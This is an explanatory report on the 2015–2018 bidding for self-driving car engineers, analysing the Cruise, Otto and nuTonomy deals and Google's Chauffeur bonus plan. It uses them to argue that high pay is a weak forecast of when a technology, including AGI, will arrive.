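# The 2015–2018 bidding for self-driving car engineers and what it says about reading AI pay as a forecast

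## What was the contest for self-driving engineers, and why read pay as a forecast?

Between 2015 and 2018, technology companies, carmakers and ride-hailing firms competed for the few engineers who knew how to make a car drive itself. Google, Uber and General Motors were among the main bidders. Some companies hired researchers individually or by the dozen. Others bought whole start-ups mainly for their staff, a practice called acqui-hiring. The hope of running robotaxis, taxis with no human driver in the car, motivated much of the bidding, and many bidders expected to have them within a few years.

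The episode is of interest outside the car industry because people treated the hiring as a forecast. If well-informed companies would pay millions of dollars for one engineer, driverless cars presumably had to be close. Some writers now reason in the same way about the pay of AI researchers. Others take the self-driving case as a warning: Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". (A timeline, in this usage, is the date by which someone expects a technology to arrive.)

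### What the engineers had to build

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the four tasks of a self-driving system in order. Perception software uses data from the car's sensors to identify the drivable road and the position and speed of everything on it. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a safe and comfortable path, and control software turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, for example, the system has to detect both, allow for the cyclist swinging out, choose between slowing down and passing, and carry out that choice smoothly. Many systems also use a detailed map. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, records lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks before its cars start work in a new area.

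A car that can do all of this most of the time may still be a test car, which carries a safety driver to take over when the system fails. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the state's rules for road tests, allows the driver to be the company's employee, contractor or designee, and requires the company to certify that the driver is competent. In October 2010 Google promised, in an announcement quoted in Memex's *What Google's driving at*, to keep a trained safety driver behind the wheel at all times. That month Carnegie Mellon University (2010) reported that Google's eight cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with only slight human help, and a little over 1,000 miles with none.

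A robotaxi has no driver to give that help. Much of its attraction was that companies would not have to pay one. Uber was paying drivers about 75% of its income in 2016, according to *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (Griffith, 2016), so a car that still needed a person at the wheel would have saved it very little. Google's designs went furthest, with the prototypes in its *Just press go* having no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal.

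California law makes the same distinction between testing and business. California DMV (2025) defines "deployment" to include use by the general public and transport for a fee. From September 2014 the state required a driver in every test car, and CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* gives April 2018 as the earliest date for permits to test without one. So for most of the bidding, no company could have obtained permission to run a robotaxi on California's public roads, however good its engineers were.

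### Why so few people had the skills

Much of the field's practical experience in 2015 came from three races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won. The third race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, took place in a mock city with other traffic. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh won. Google's co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch, and two years later he asked Sebastian Thrun, one of the leaders of the Stanford team, to start a self-driving project at Google. Thrun's first hires were all veterans of the Urban Challenge, according to New Equipment Digest (2017). By late 2010 the team still had only about 15 members, eight of them with ties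 to Carnegie Mellon.

Universities could not quickly train more of these engineers. William "Red" Whittaker, who had led Carnegie Mellon's race teams, complained in Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* that it took him ten years to make a roboticist "and an instant for them to disappear". Thrun recalled in Business Insider's *The 'father of the self-driving car' wants to solve the talent drought* that he had filled places on the Google project by raiding other departments and training the recruits as they worked.

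By September 2016 Thrun was putting the "going rate" at $10 million a person, in an interview reported by Benzinga's *10 million is the going rate to hire an autonomous driving expert* (2016). That figure is the price of an acquisition divided by the number of employees acquired. Thrun stood to gain from a shortage, which would help enrolment in the self-driving engineering course that his online school, Udacity, was launching. *Looking to Work on Self-Driving Cars?* (Korosec, 2016) reported figures from the job site Indeed showing that nearly 100 companies were advertising such jobs, but that in the United States job-seekers' interest exceeded the number of openings. The shortage was therefore probably of people who had already done this work.

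### Who was bidding

- Google had run its project since 2009 and spun it out as Waymo in 2016; Waymo has since passed 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).
- Uber announced a Pittsburgh research centre with Carnegie Mellon University (2015), hired 40 or 50 of the roughly 150 researchers at the university's robotics engineering centre, and bought the self-driving truck start-up Otto the following year.
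- General Motors took a stake in the ride-hailing company Lyft and in March 2016 bought Cruise, a start-up in San Francisco.
- Ford committed up to $1 billion to Argo AI, whose co-founder Bryan Salesky had led the software work on Carnegie Mellon's winning car.
- Toyota was spending $1 billion on a research institute with a staff of 200.
- Apple and Tesla competed with Google, and with each other, for experienced staff.
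- Zoox and Aurora, start-ups with race veterans among their founders or leaders, were after the same recruits.

Nobody has a reliable total for this. Korn Ferry's *The Human Talent War Steering Driverless Cars* (2017) gives $3 billion to $5 billion for the car industry alone, but attributes the range only to "some estimates", and Korn Ferry is itself a recruitment firm. Figures for single deals can also mislead, because press reports tend to give the headline price, which counts every payment that might fall due. Part of that can be contingent pay, which is money or shares that the buyer hands over only if staff stay or reach set milestones. The buyer may therefore have committed to pay much less than the headline price.

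### From a price to a prediction

Observers drew conclusions from the hiring almost at once. When Uber recruited from Carnegie Mellon in 2015, Higher Ed Dive described a familiar pattern in which industry moves in once a new technology is close to market. Thrun told Popular Science that the scale of the recruiting surprised him, and he took it as "a sign of confidence, that the age of robotics has begun". Both were reading a pay signal, meaning whatever an outsider infers about an employer's beliefs from what it pays.

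People now read AI pay as a forecast too. In *The $100M Worker*, Pueyo (2026) promises that readers who understand the logic of pay packages above $100 million will also understand when to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities).

Reading a price as a forecast can be reasonable. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish do it with interest rates. If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, or to end it, they would see less point in saving, and real interest rates would be high. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so either investors did not expect AI that soon or the market was wrong. Bonds differ from engineers, though, because an investor who thinks a bond's price is wrong can bet against it, which helps correct the price. A company that thinks a rival is overpaying for an engineer can do little except decline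 to bid, so the price outsiders see comes from the keenest buyer.

Spelled out, the inference from pay has two steps:

1. A company that pays a great deal for engineers must expect a large and early reward.
2. The company knows more than outsiders do, so its expectation is probably right.

Either can fail. A company may pay a great deal without expecting an early reward, for instance because it is afraid. One car executive told Griffith that nobody wanted to "get iPod-ed like the music industry". A carmaker with that fear might buy a team as insurance while privately thinking that robotaxis were a long way off. It is also hard to infer a date from the Cruise purchase. General Motors had a driverless ride service in mind, but when the two companies met, Cruise had no plan for bringing its technology to market and had considered uses ranging from pizza delivery to trucks.

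Scarcity can also push up pay, even when companies don't expect success soon. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which a small edge in ability is worth a very large difference in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market and several slightly weaker people cannot replace that person. Epoch AI adds that top researchers know trade secrets, and that a race makes even a small improvement in a company's chances valuable. In this account, pay depends mostly on how much a company expects to gain by succeeding or to lose if a rival succeeds. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* likewise attributes today's AI pay to the size of the "perceived AI prize". A company might reasonably bid as much for a share of a vast market fifteen years away as for a share of a modest one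 three years away, so an outsider who sees only the bid cannot tell which market the company has in mind.

The claim that the company knows best has some merit, since the bidders had test results that outsiders never saw and employed the people who had won the races, but those people disagreed with one another. Salesky and Chris Urmson had built Carnegie Mellon's winning car together. In November 2017, New Equipment Digest reported that Salesky dismissed anyone who thought self-driving vehicles would be commonplace within a few years. Urmson, who had led Google's project before moving to Aurora, was famous for predicting that they would arrive before his son, by then 14, could get a driver's licence. A year earlier, Griffith had found forecasts ranging from the following year to 2050. Since the forecasts differed so widely, inside knowledge cannot have been enough to make one probably right.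 It may also have been the wrong kind of knowledge, because a company's test records show how often its car fails today, but not how long the remaining failures will take to fix. Urmson himself said it was "comparatively easy to get to the point where it mostly works".

### Right about what?

Pay, read as a forecast, could be right or wrong about when robotaxis will arrive, how large their market will be, and which company will win it. Even a company with sound expectations could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

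The predicted date for the arrival of robotaxis is the simplest part of the forecast to check, provided that everyone means the same event. Robotaxis have arrived when a service sells rides to the public with the driver's seat empty, so a demonstration with a safety driver does not count.

The size of the market is harder to pin down, because people at the time were measuring different things. Korn Ferry cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that autonomous technology could be a $42 billion market in 2025. According to Griffith, Ford was interested in a market for transportation services that it valued at $5.4 trillion, more than a hundred times as much. A bidder using the larger figure could justify paying far more for the same engineer than one using the smaller figure, even if both expected the technology to work at the same time.

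Most of the bidders may have been bound to be wrong about who would win. Korn Ferry warned that the developer of a good but second-best technology might have to write off its whole effort. By early 2018, 50 companies held California permits to test with a driver. If the market had room for only a handful of them, most would lose despite their spending, whether robotaxis came in 2020 or in 2040.

Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A shareholder in General Motors needed to know whether Cruise would win. A city deciding whether to build another car park cared mainly about the date and the size, and hardly at all about which company made the cars. Somebody who uses AI salaries to predict when AGI will arrive needs only the date, which is hard to infer from pay because fear, scarcity or the size of the prize could also explain high salaries.

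## What did the companies pay, and how much of it was guaranteed?

Reporters covering the self-driving deals usually had only the headline price. Better figures for Cruise came out later in General Motors' accounts, and for Otto in a lawsuit. When the deals closed, General Motors paid more than half of Cruise's reported price, while Uber paid almost none of Otto's.

### Uber's recruits from Carnegie Mellon

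Uber first hired people directly instead of buying a company. In early 2015 it took 40 staff from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, around the time it announced a research partnership with the university. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) describes them as four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians. Kell's *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* (2015) cites a Wall Street Journal count of six principal investigators (the scientists who lead funded projects) and 34 engineers. The breakdowns may differ only because a scientist can lead a project without belonging to the faculty. Kell puts the centre's staff before the hires at more than 100 engineers and scientists, and other accounts put it at roughly 150, so Uber took between a quarter and two-fifths of them.

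A researcher told the Journal that Uber had offered some scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to NextShark's *Uber Poached Driverless Car Engineers With Six-Figure Bonuses and Double Salaries*, these sums were bonuses, and Uber also doubled salaries. This evidence is thin and concerns only some of the 40 recruits, but it gives a sense of scale. If Uber had paid each of the 40 a $500,000 bonus, which is probably a high estimate, the total would have been $20 million. Neither account mentions milestones, so the recruits could probably count on most of the money as they would on a salary.

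Uber also gave the university $5.5 million in September 2015 for a professorship and doctoral students. Some faculty told Reuters they saw the gift as an attempt to make amends. Projects at the robotics centre had brought in an average of $27 million a year between 2011 and 2015, but the university expected only $14 million in the year after the departures because several of those who left had been leading funded work. More than a year after the announcement, the partnership had produced no joint projects. Counting the gift as part of the price adds about $140,000 per recruit, but the total is still far below what Uber promised for Otto's staff a year later.

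### General Motors and Cruise

When General Motors announced in March 2016 that it was buying Cruise, Fortune reported a price of just over $1 billion. In July, GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, told investors it had paid about $600 million. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, went back to Fortune's sources, who stood by the higher figure, one of them after checking the deal documents. Both figures can be correct because they cover different payments.

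The lower figure appears in General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2016, its annual report to the American securities regulator. The deal closed on 12 May, and the company paid $581 million that day, made up of $291 million in cash and about $290 million in newly issued General Motors shares, valued at that day's market price. The sellers received this much regardless of what later happened to robotaxis.

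General Motors also signed further agreements with Cruise's people. Some would pay key individuals for staying, and others would pay awards when the team reached particular technical and commercial milestones. The annual report gives no total for these. Primack thought that the $1 billion also took in three other items:

- cash in escrow, which a third party holds until the conditions of a sale are met
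- earn-outs, which are extra payments to the sellers if the business hits its targets
- compensation for employees whose Cruise shares had not yet vested, meaning that the shares were not yet theirs to keep

A General Motors spokesman said the company regarded any payout above the $581 million as a cost of employing people, not of buying Cruise. The remaining $420 million or so, about two-fifths of the headline price, was mostly contingent pay. It also included an unknown amount of cash in escrow, which sellers normally receive unless something goes wrong, so the guaranteed part of the deal may have been somewhat more than $581 million.

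In its accounts, General Motors assigned $130 million of the price to intangible assets, mainly research that Cruise had not finished, subtracted $39 million for deferred taxes net of other assets, and recorded the remaining $490 million as goodwill. Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. Under American accounting rules, a buyer cannot list a workforce as a separate asset, so the $490 million includes anything General Motors paid for the engineers themselves.

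General Motors attributed the $490 million of goodwill mainly to expected "synergies", the extra value of combining Cruise with a carmaker. The accounts don't show how much of that value depended on particular people, so it would be wrong to treat the whole amount as the price of the staff. But General Motors valued Cruise's unfinished technology at less than a quarter of what it paid at closing, which supports the view that the deal was largely an acqui-hire.

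The closing payment for Cruise was also modest relative to General Motors' spending, though large for a company of 40 people that, as Fortune noted, had yet to launch a product. It equaled about 7% of the $8.1 billion General Motors spent on research and development in 2016. In January of that year, General Motors had paid only a little less, $500 million, for 9% of Lyft.

### Uber and Otto

Uber bought Otto in August 2016 for a reported $680 million. The terms are unusually well known because Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, and the lawsuit forced Uber's executives to testify under oath and brought their emails into court. Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski, a star engineer on Google's project before he co-founded Otto, of downloading more than 14,000 confidential files shortly before he resigned. It used the high price as evidence that Uber had been buying stolen technology, so Waymo had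 a reason to present the price as large, and Uber had a reason to present it as small and uncertain. The documents and sworn testimony are therefore more useful than either side's description of them.

Before Levandowski formed his company, Uber was already planning to tie the money to results. *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (Alsup, 2017), an order by the judge in the case, gives the dates. By 13 January 2016, Uber executives had prepared a document called "NewCo Milestones v5" for Levandowski to review. He formed Ottomotto, the main Otto company, on 15 January and left Google on 27 January. John Bares, who ran Uber's self-driving team in Pittsburgh, wrote to a colleague that the list of deliverables was "a high bar for sure", and that the money Levandowski wanted was too.

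Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the purchase, testified at the trial in February 2018 that he had wanted to hire Levandowski, while Levandowski had wanted to start a company. According to Courthouse News, Kalanick said he had looked for an arrangement that would let both men feel they had got their way. If so, the purchase was close to a job offer, though a very large and complicated one.

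Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's head of corporate development, gave the actual terms in a deposition (testimony given under oath before a trial). IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* reported them when the court released part of the text. Uber had paid $100,000 in cash and promised to issue about 12 million of its own shares, all contingent on milestones. Those shares were about 0.8% of the company, and IEEE Spectrum valued them at $566 million using Uber's 2016 valuation. The press figure of $680 million was based on Otto getting a full 1%. At the trial, Waymo's lawyer put the milestone payments at $592 million, which is close enough to suggest he was describing the same shares at a slightly different price.

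It is unclear whether the $100,000 was the total or the amount for each employee. IEEE Spectrum presumed that each of Otto's 90 or so employees received it, which would mean Uber guaranteed $10 million at most, or about 1.5% of the headline price. The Information had reported, however, that Uber acquired Otto's shares without paying anything upfront "apart from some nominal cash to close the deal". That sounds much more like a single payment of $100,000, or roughly $1,100 per employee.

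Everything else depended on the milestones, and it is hard to tell how strict they were. Many concerned lidar, the laser sensor that maps a car's surroundings in three dimensions. One was to detect a pedestrian in a black jacket and jeans. The agreement set deadlines, but Kalanick testified that the team could "still get the entire incentive without hitting those deadlines", provided that the driverless car programme succeeded overall. He had a motive for playing the deadlines down, since Waymo's lawyer was suggesting that the deadlines had given Levandowski an incentive to use Google's designs. If Kalanick was right, the team could also do its own work well and collect less than it hoped if Uber's wider programme failed.

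#### How much of the promised stock the team could still earn

Uber promised Levandowski 5.31 million of the 12 million shares, by far the largest portion. Waymo's lawyers valued his holding at about $250 million. They noted that his shares had a vesting date of 28 January 2016, the day after he left Google, though an Uber spokesperson told reporters that the company had set that date retroactively after the purchase, TechYes reported. But Uber fired him in May 2017, after he invoked his constitutional right not to testify in the lawsuit, and the company told the court that none of his shares had vested.

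His departure left about 6.69 million shares for everyone else on the Otto team. The Japanese investor SoftBank was then proposing to buy Uber shares at $33 each, about a third below the price in the company's previous funding round. At $33, those shares would have been worth $221 million, less than a third of the headline price.

That figure is often the last one people give for Otto, but it is only an estimate of what the team could still earn, and it could be too high or too low. It may be too high because staff who left may have given up their shares. Claire Delaunay, another co-founder, had gone to the chipmaker Nvidia, and other engineers had joined rivals, including Zoox and Argo. *Last Otto Co-Founder Leaves Uber After Contentious Acquisition* (Gurman and Newcomer, 2018) reports that all four co-founders had left by April 2018, and that Uber had still not paid much of the $680 million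 because payment depended on milestones. The estimate may also be too low, because the share price recovered. Uber sold shares to the public at $45 in May 2019, according to the company filings in CapEdge's *Google v. Levandowski & Ron; Google v. Levandowski*. At that price, the 6.69 million shares would have been worth about $301 million. So even if everybody except Levandowski had stayed and met every condition, the team's stock would have been worth less than half of what the newspapers reported in 2016.

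#### The trucking company and the legal bills

Levandowski and his co-founder Lior Ron also had a second company, Otto Trucking, whose owners were to receive a share of the profits from Uber's trucking business. Press reports put that share at 20% and described it as a bonus on top of the $680 million. It was potentially worth more than the stock. Bloomberg's *Otto Co-Founder Returns to Uber to Run Trucking Business* (2018) reported that Uber could have owed billions of dollars if trucking had become extremely profitable. The profit share was also the most speculative part of the deal, because Uber had no profits from self-driving trucks to share. A manager in Uber's deals team testified that Levandowski's dismissal had lowered the maximum the owners could earn from it.

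Two years after the announcement, Uber said it had never technically completed the Otto Trucking purchase. It renegotiated, and in August 2018 Otto Trucking's owners accepted shares in Uber Freight instead of the share of profits. Part of the self-driving team's pay therefore became a stake in Uber Freight, which by then was an app that matched human truck drivers with loads. Uber would not disclose the value it had put on Uber Freight.

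The co-founders therefore received something, but much less than the headline figure. Levandowski got none of his 5.31 million Uber shares, but he got Uber Freight shares, which he was selling in August 2018 to a venture capital firm and other shareholders. Ron, who had left in March, also had a claim to Uber Freight shares through Otto Trucking, and he returned to run Uber Freight. There seems to be no public record of what Delaunay and Don Burnette, the fourth co-founder, kept when they left.

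Uber had also agreed to indemnify Levandowski and Ron against certain legal claims, which no headline price included. Google had begun arbitration against both men in 2016 over the recruiting of its employees and the founding of a competitor. In March 2019 the arbitrators made an interim award of $127 million against Levandowski and another $1 million against the two jointly. Ron settled with Google in February 2020 for about $10 million, which Uber paid. Uber disputed whether it had to cover Levandowski too. He went bankrupt, and also claimed that Uber had broken its agreement with Otto Trucking. In 2022 a court approved a confidential settlement between Uber and Levandowski, so the final cost of his part of the deal is unknown.

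Uber settled Waymo's own lawsuit in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth $245 million, more than IEEE Spectrum's estimate for the entire remaining Otto team. The settlement is part of what Otto cost Uber, but it doesn't show what Uber was willing to pay for engineers in August 2016, since Uber can hardly have intended to make that payment.

### nuTonomy and Argo AI

Delphi, a car parts supplier, made a much simpler deal for nuTonomy, a Boston start-up writing complete self-driving software for taxi-like services. AI Online's *Delphi reaches agreement to acquire nuTonomy* (2017) gives the terms as $400 million upfront and about $50 million in earn-outs. nuTonomy had three years to reach the milestones for the earn-outs, according to Associated Press' *Delphi acquires self-driving startup nuTonomy for $450m* (2017). Delphi (2017) announced on 21 November that it had completed the purchase,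 less than a month after the deal was announced in October.

About 89% of this headline price was guaranteed, compared with about 58% for Cruise and less than 2% for Otto. The age of the companies may explain part of the difference. nuTonomy was four years old and had partnerships with Lyft and the French carmaker PSA, so Delphi had a record to look at. Otto was about seven months old when Uber agreed to buy it, mainly to hire the man who was selling it. Delphi may also have negotiated less hard, or the sellers may have insisted on money at once. The published terms do not show which of these reasons mattered.

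Ford committed up to $1 billion to Argo AI to take a stake in the young company and finance its work. The deal often appears in the same lists as these purchases, but a company can spend that kind of investment over time on test cars and computers as well as engineers. Dividing the $1 billion by the number of people at Argo on the day of the announcement therefore wouldn't show what anyone had agreed to pay them.

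### Ordinary salaries

Paysa, a firm that analysed pay data, estimated in spring 2017 that top self-driving engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area earned an average of $295,000 a year, including annual bonuses and shares, with a range of $232,000 to $405,000. EEDesignIt's *Engineering jobs in the Autonomous car race in Silicon Valley*, which reproduces a Forbes article, also gives Paysa's figures for Google and Uber, which were then fighting in court. Google was offering $283,000 plus a $30,000 signing bonus, and Uber was offering $348,000.

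Dice's *Google Shows You Can Pay Tech Pros Too Much* (2017) put the average American technology salary in 2016 at $96,370. Paysa's average is not strictly comparable, because it included shares and bonuses and covered only leading engineers in one of the most expensive parts of the country. The premium for knowing how to build a self-driving car was probably smaller than the threefold difference between the two averages suggests.

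Paysa's estimate for Google also seems to describe a typical offer to a new recruit. An outsider would learn very little from it about the pay of engineers who had joined Google's project early, some of whom received bonuses in the millions under a separate plan.

Even so, these salary figures are much closer than the acquisition prices to what a company paid for one more engineer in 2017. The salaries were high, and Paysa counted more than 200 vacancies, but an experienced professional in several other fields might have earned as much. A reader would have concluded from the salaries alone that the skill was scarce and valuable, but would have expected something extraordinary only after seeing the acquisitions.

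### Where the "$10 million" came from

Sebastian Thrun's "going rate" of $10 million a person made the acquisitions famous. *How's that High School Diploma Treating You?* (Broderick, 2016), a blog post that reproduces part of the original Recode article, quotes him more fully and shows how he arrived at the figure. Thrun said that Uber had just bought a company with 70 employees "for almost $700 million" and that General Motors had spent $1 billion on Cruise. He called these "mostly talent acquisitions" and then gave his figure.

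Thrun's "going rate" of $10 million per person was apparently the Otto price per head, rounded up a little, since $700 million divided by 70 is $10 million. The Cruise deal works out to $25 million per person ($1 billion divided by 40), and the two deals combined to about $15.5 million. Uber had guaranteed almost none of the Otto price, but Thrun may not have known that when he spoke in September 2016, well before Poetzscher's testimony became public.

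The results change a great deal with the price and the staff count that go into the division:

| Deal | Price used | Total | Staff | Price per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Headline price | $1 billion | 40 | $25 million |
| Cruise | Paid at closing | $581 million | 40 | $14.5 million |
| Otto | Headline price | $680 million | 70 | $9.7 million |
| Otto | Headline price | $680 million | 90 | $7.6 million |
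| Otto | Shares left after Levandowski's dismissal, at $33 | $221 million | 90 | $2.5 million |
| nuTonomy | Headline price | $450 million | 100 | $4.5 million |
| nuTonomy | Paid at closing | $400 million | 100 | $4 million |

Otto's price per employee is almost three-quarters lower using the lowest figure than using the highest. The ranking of the deals also changes: Otto cost around twice as much per employee as nuTonomy by headline price, but only nuTonomy had substantial guaranteed money, at $4 million per employee compared with at most about $100,000 for Otto.

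Thrun said Otto had a staff of 70, while IEEE Spectrum reported more than 90 employees. Otto was still recruiting in the weeks before the sale, and two Waymo employees joined it in late July 2016, so Thrun may have been using an older number. He may also have been counting only technical staff. At nuTonomy, 70 of the 100 employees were engineers and scientists, and counting only them would raise the headline price per head from $4.5 million to $6.4 million. Either count is valid, but readers can't interpret a price per head without knowing which people it includes.

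The calculation has two other problems that better data on prices and staff would not fix. First, it assigns the whole price to the employees and none to the software, test vehicles and contracts. Counting only the goodwill from the Cruise purchase would lower the closing figure from $14.5 million per employee to about $12 million, and even that includes whatever General Motors hoped to gain from combining the two businesses. Second, the money from a sale goes to the company's owners, who may include outside investors, so an engineer at an acquired start-up could receive far less than the average.

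Otto is the only case where the split is partly known. Levandowski's 5.31 million shares were about 44% of the total. If the rest had been divided equally among 89 colleagues, each would have been promised shares worth about $3.5 million at Uber's 2016 valuation. The other co-founders presumably received much more than an equal share, so a typical Otto engineer was promised considerably less than $3.5 million, in shares of a private company and on conditions that the engineer could not meet alone. That was still a remarkable offer for someone who might otherwise have earned $295,000 a year, but it was far less than $10 million, or about 34 years of that salary.

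Even so, Jalopnik was still using the larger number after the lawsuit had begun. Its *This One Paragraph Illustrates The Insane Payouts* gave the going rate as up to "$10 million a head" and mentioned, in the same passage, the $120 million bonus that Google had arranged for Levandowski.

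## How did Google's bonus plan turn a valuation into pay?

Levandowski's $120 million bonus came from a plan that Google devised years before Uber or General Motors began bidding for engineers. The self-driving project, then called Project Chauffeur, was part of Google, so its engineers could not own shares in it as they might have at a start-up. The Chauffeur Bonus Plan imitated those shares by paying engineers more as Google's own estimate of the project's value rose. By the end of 2015, that estimate was high enough to make several engineers rich, although the project had no commercial service.

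### From award to payment

One of the fullest accounts of the plan is Daily Herald's *Supersized payouts fuel departures at Google car project*, a Bloomberg report from February 2017 that relied on unnamed people familiar with it. Together with later court filings, it gives this sequence:

1. From about 2010, Google gave some of the team bonuses and equity in the project on top of their cash salaries, and set these awards aside in a special entity.
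2. From time to time, Google valued the project.
3. After several years, Google used the valuations to set a multiplier, and applied it to the awards each person had built up.
4. Google then paid out some or all of the result, with large payments in late 2015 and, at least in Levandowski's case, another in 2016.

One team member had a multiplier of 16 on awards built up over four years, but other people's multipliers may have been different. The plan's starting date is also a little uncertain, because Uber's lawyers said Google agreed to it after buying two of Levandowski's companies in 2011. An informal arrangement may have come before the written one.

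In his 2020 lawsuit against Uber, *Debtor’s Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Specific Performance, and Damages*, Levandowski said the plan paid each member a percentage of the project's valuation, starting at the end of 2015. He didn't mention a multiplier. The two descriptions are compatible, because if the multiplier was the number of times the project had grown in value, each person's payment would also be a fixed percentage of the latest valuation.

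Google reportedly valued the project at $4.5 billion at the end of 2015. Under this simple version of the formula, a multiplier of 16 would mean the project was worth about $280 million when Google made the awards. The real formula is not public and may have been more complicated.

### Who decided what the project was worth

Uber's lawyers wrote in July 2017 that the size of the bonus depended on Google's own valuation of the business, according to Courthouse News' *Jury Won't Hear 'Motive' for Theft of Waymo Secrets*. Google may have had help from an outside appraiser, but no outside investor had to invest at that valuation. Cruise's closing price was firmer evidence of value because a buyer paid it.

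A company that pays bonuses based on a valuation it sets has a reason to keep that valuation low. Levandowski apparently worried about this. In Business Insider's *Uber says its former engineer had a good reason to allegedly take*, Uber's lawyers describe Google's "grudging attitude" to the bonus and argue that he had reason to expect a low valuation or no payment. Google disputed his right to the bonus before paying it.

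Uber had a motive for telling this story, because it needed an innocent explanation for the files Levandowski had downloaded. Kalanick testified that Levandowski wanted them as proof that he had earned his bonus. But Uber (2020) later quoted Levandowski's plea agreement, in which he admitted downloading one Google document to benefit himself and Uber. That admission damages Uber's explanation of the downloads, but not its point that Google controlled the valuation. If Google had a reason to aim low, a valuation of $4.5 billion is fairly good evidence that it thought the project was valuable.

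The payments also depended on milestones. In early 2016 Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told analysts that the quarter's costs had risen partly because of "project milestones in Other Bets established several years ago". Other Bets is Alphabet's name for its newer businesses, and one of Bloomberg's sources said she was referring to the car project's pay. Operating expenses were $6.6 billion, about $800 million more than a year earlier. The bonuses were only part of that increase, so they probably cost well under $800 million.

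Neither Porat nor Bloomberg's sources specified the milestones, but those behind the 2015 payments can't have required a commercial launch, because a public service was still years away. By the time of the payments, Google's cars had driven more than a million autonomous miles, Toyota and Tesla had announced their own plans, and analysts were predicting that the technology would transform the car industry. The miles were evidence of technical progress, but the announcements and predictions mainly showed that other people had become optimistic too. If they helped raise the valuation, the bonuses partly reflected that optimism and were not independent evidence that it was justified.

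### A worked example

Suppose that by the end of 2015 Google had set aside $500,000 in awards for one engineer, and that the engineer's multiplier was 16. The payment would be:

$500,000 × 16 = $8 million

The project had no income from passengers at that point, and the calculation didn't include passenger income. If Google had valued the project at half as much, the multiplier under the simple formula would have been 8, and the engineer would have received $4 million for the same work. Once Google had paid the $8 million, the engineer could normally keep it regardless of when, or whether, robotaxis arrived.

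The $8 million partly reflects a forecast, since a business with no income is worth only what it may earn later. But we can't tell from the payment, just as we can't tell from a high bid for an engineer, when those earnings were expected.

Google agreed to the plan's terms around 2010 or 2011 and was still bound by them in 2015. The $8 million therefore came from those earlier terms, not from Google's view in 2015 of what it had to offer to hire or keep such an engineer. That amount might have been much lower.

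### What Levandowski received

Levandowski said Google gave him the highest initial percentage of anyone in the plan. According to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski’s tactics to protect wealth from creditors* (2021), he received $50.6 million in December 2015 and $75.9 million in July 2016, a total of $126.5 million. His own complaint gives a total of just over $127 million and dates the second payment to mid-August. Waymo (2017) put the amount at about $120 million. When Uber's lawyer asked Larry Page whether the bonus had exceeded $120 million, Page said he didn't know the exact amount "but that sounds correct" (BuzzFeed News, *Here Are 9 Things Larry Page Couldn't Remember About Google*).

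The differences between these figures are too small to matter much. If both payments were based on the $4.5 billion valuation, Levandowski's share of the project was about 2.8%. The second may have been based on a later valuation, which would change the percentage.

About 60% of the money reached Levandowski after he resigned in January 2016. Uber said that when he left, Google still owed him tens of millions of dollars that were not due for another six months. Google therefore still owed him money while he was building Otto and negotiating its sale to Uber. If he was right about the date of the second payment, it arrived within days of Uber completing the purchase on 18 August. Under Uber's contingent pay terms, by contrast, he lost all his Uber shares when the company fired him.

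### Why people left

The plan probably helped keep the team together until late 2015. Departures increased in 2016, according to the Daily Herald, and some of the most senior people left.

Levandowski told investigators in March 2016 that Otto had about 30 employees, 16 of them from Google. Chris Urmson left Google in August and was soon working on a start-up. Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) listed his exit among the events of a single month, with Uber's purchase of Otto and confirmation from Ford and General Motors that they planned self-driving taxi services. Bryan Salesky, another former Google executive, started Argo AI, which Ford agreed to fund in February 2017. So rivals were buying or funding companies led by people who had recently left Google, some of them with large bonuses.

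Bloomberg's sources thought the money was one reason for the departures. They said several veterans no longer needed a secure job and had less financial incentive to stay, and two sources called the payouts "F-you money". The timing fits this explanation, but the sources were anonymous and did not say how many people would have stayed if Google had paid them less.

They also gave other reasons. Some staff were frustrated by the pace of progress or had doubts about John Krafcik, the project's new leader. Others wanted to start their own companies, and rivals were recruiting heavily.

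Levandowski's case suggests the money made it easier for him to leave but wasn't why he first considered it. Waymo's lawyers dated his first conversations with Uber about self-driving technology to May 2015, and Uber dated talks about a commercial deal to that autumn. Both dates are before his first large payment, though he already knew he was due one. Levandowski said he was unhappy with the project's direction and slow progress, and believed self-driving trucks could reach the market much sooner than cars. Page remembered more personal complaints, including that Levandowski was tired of dealing with people who didn't like him. Sebastian Thrun, who had helped design the bonus plan, introduced him to Kalanick.

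Some of Google's engineers were leaving because they thought the project was moving too slowly. They may have blamed the management and not the technology, and Levandowski clearly still believed in self-driving vehicles. But their frustration would have helped anyone trying to guess when the project would succeed. An outsider in 2016 could not have inferred it from the size of the bonuses, and could easily have taken them as a sign that the engineers were close to success.

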